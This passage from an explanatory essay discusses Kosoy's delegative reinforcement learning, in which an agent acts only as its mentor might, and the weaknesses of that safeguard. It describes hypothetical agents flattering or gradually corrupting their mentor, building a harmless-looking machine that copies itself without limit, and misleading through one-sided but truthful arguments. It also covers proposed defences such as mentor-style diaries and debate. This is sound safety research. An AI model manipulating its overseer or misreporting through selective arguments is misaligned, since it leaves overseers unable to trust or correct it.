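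Even if the argument holds, it doesn't extend to flattery. Pessimism helps only when at least one plausible model predicts a bad result, and here both models predict a high return, because a flattered operator is satisfied and also types a high number.

### Explanations the mentor could have written

Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, addresses influence on the mentor more directly. It allows for "corrupt" states, in which the mentor's advice and the reward signal both become unreliable, and assumes that a mentor who is still reliable won't take actions that lead to one. The agent takes only actions the mentor might take, so it avoids these states too. According to *New paper* (2019), a summary from MIRI, the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, the agent's reward and advice are then never tampered with, and the mentor can't lead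 the agent into a corrupt state either.

This moves the difficulty to the mentor, who has to avoid every step that would corrupt their own judgement. The post concedes that the requirement is unrealistic for people, since it assumes a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe. MIRI mentions a later variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the mentor couldn't prevent alone.

The method also assumes a sharp line between reliable and corrupt states, but an instructor who becomes slightly more trusting with each smooth lesson never crosses an obvious line. No single lesson looks like one a sensible instructor would refuse, so the agent has no reason to stop.

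Plans the mentor doesn't understand pose a further problem. An agent might build a machine that looks harmless to the mentor but copies itself without limit. Kosoy answers that a careful mentor wouldn't build something so complicated without understanding it, so the agent couldn't either. But this restriction would also rule out many useful plans.

To make the agent less restricted, Kosoy proposes that the mentor record in a diary the reasoning behind any complicated plan before acting on it. The agent must do the same, using only explanations the mentor could have produced. It could then carry out a new plan if it can justify the plan in terms the mentor would understand and accept. This rules out some kinds of manipulation, such as a string of words that affects the reader without giving a reason, because no mentor would write that in a diary.

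Kosoy considers this defence insufficient by itself. The agent could give every argument the mentor might have thought of for a plan and omit every argument against it. The mentor could have written each sentence, but the whole would still mislead. For example, the learner driver could truthfully list ten reasons why a junction is safe and not mention the lorry. Kosoy suggests strengthening the defence with ideas from debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. An opponent would then have a reason to mention the lorry, though the person must still be able to tell which side is right.

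Kosoy also suggests a softer rule that limits how far the agent's policy may depart from the mentor's, without dividing actions into permitted and forbidden ones. The agent would aim to act as the mentor would at their best. This limit still has to be measured from a description of the mentor, and if the agent has already influenced the mentor being described, the description would include that influence.

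The 2025 proof doesn't resolve this. Plaut and colleagues start with a general framework where the right answer may depend on everything the agent has done so far, but their results on catastrophe and reward require a mentor policy fixed at the start. They suggest that later work could relax the need for exact distances, full knowledge of the current situation and a known class of policies, but they don't suggest relaxing the assumption that the mentor stays the same.
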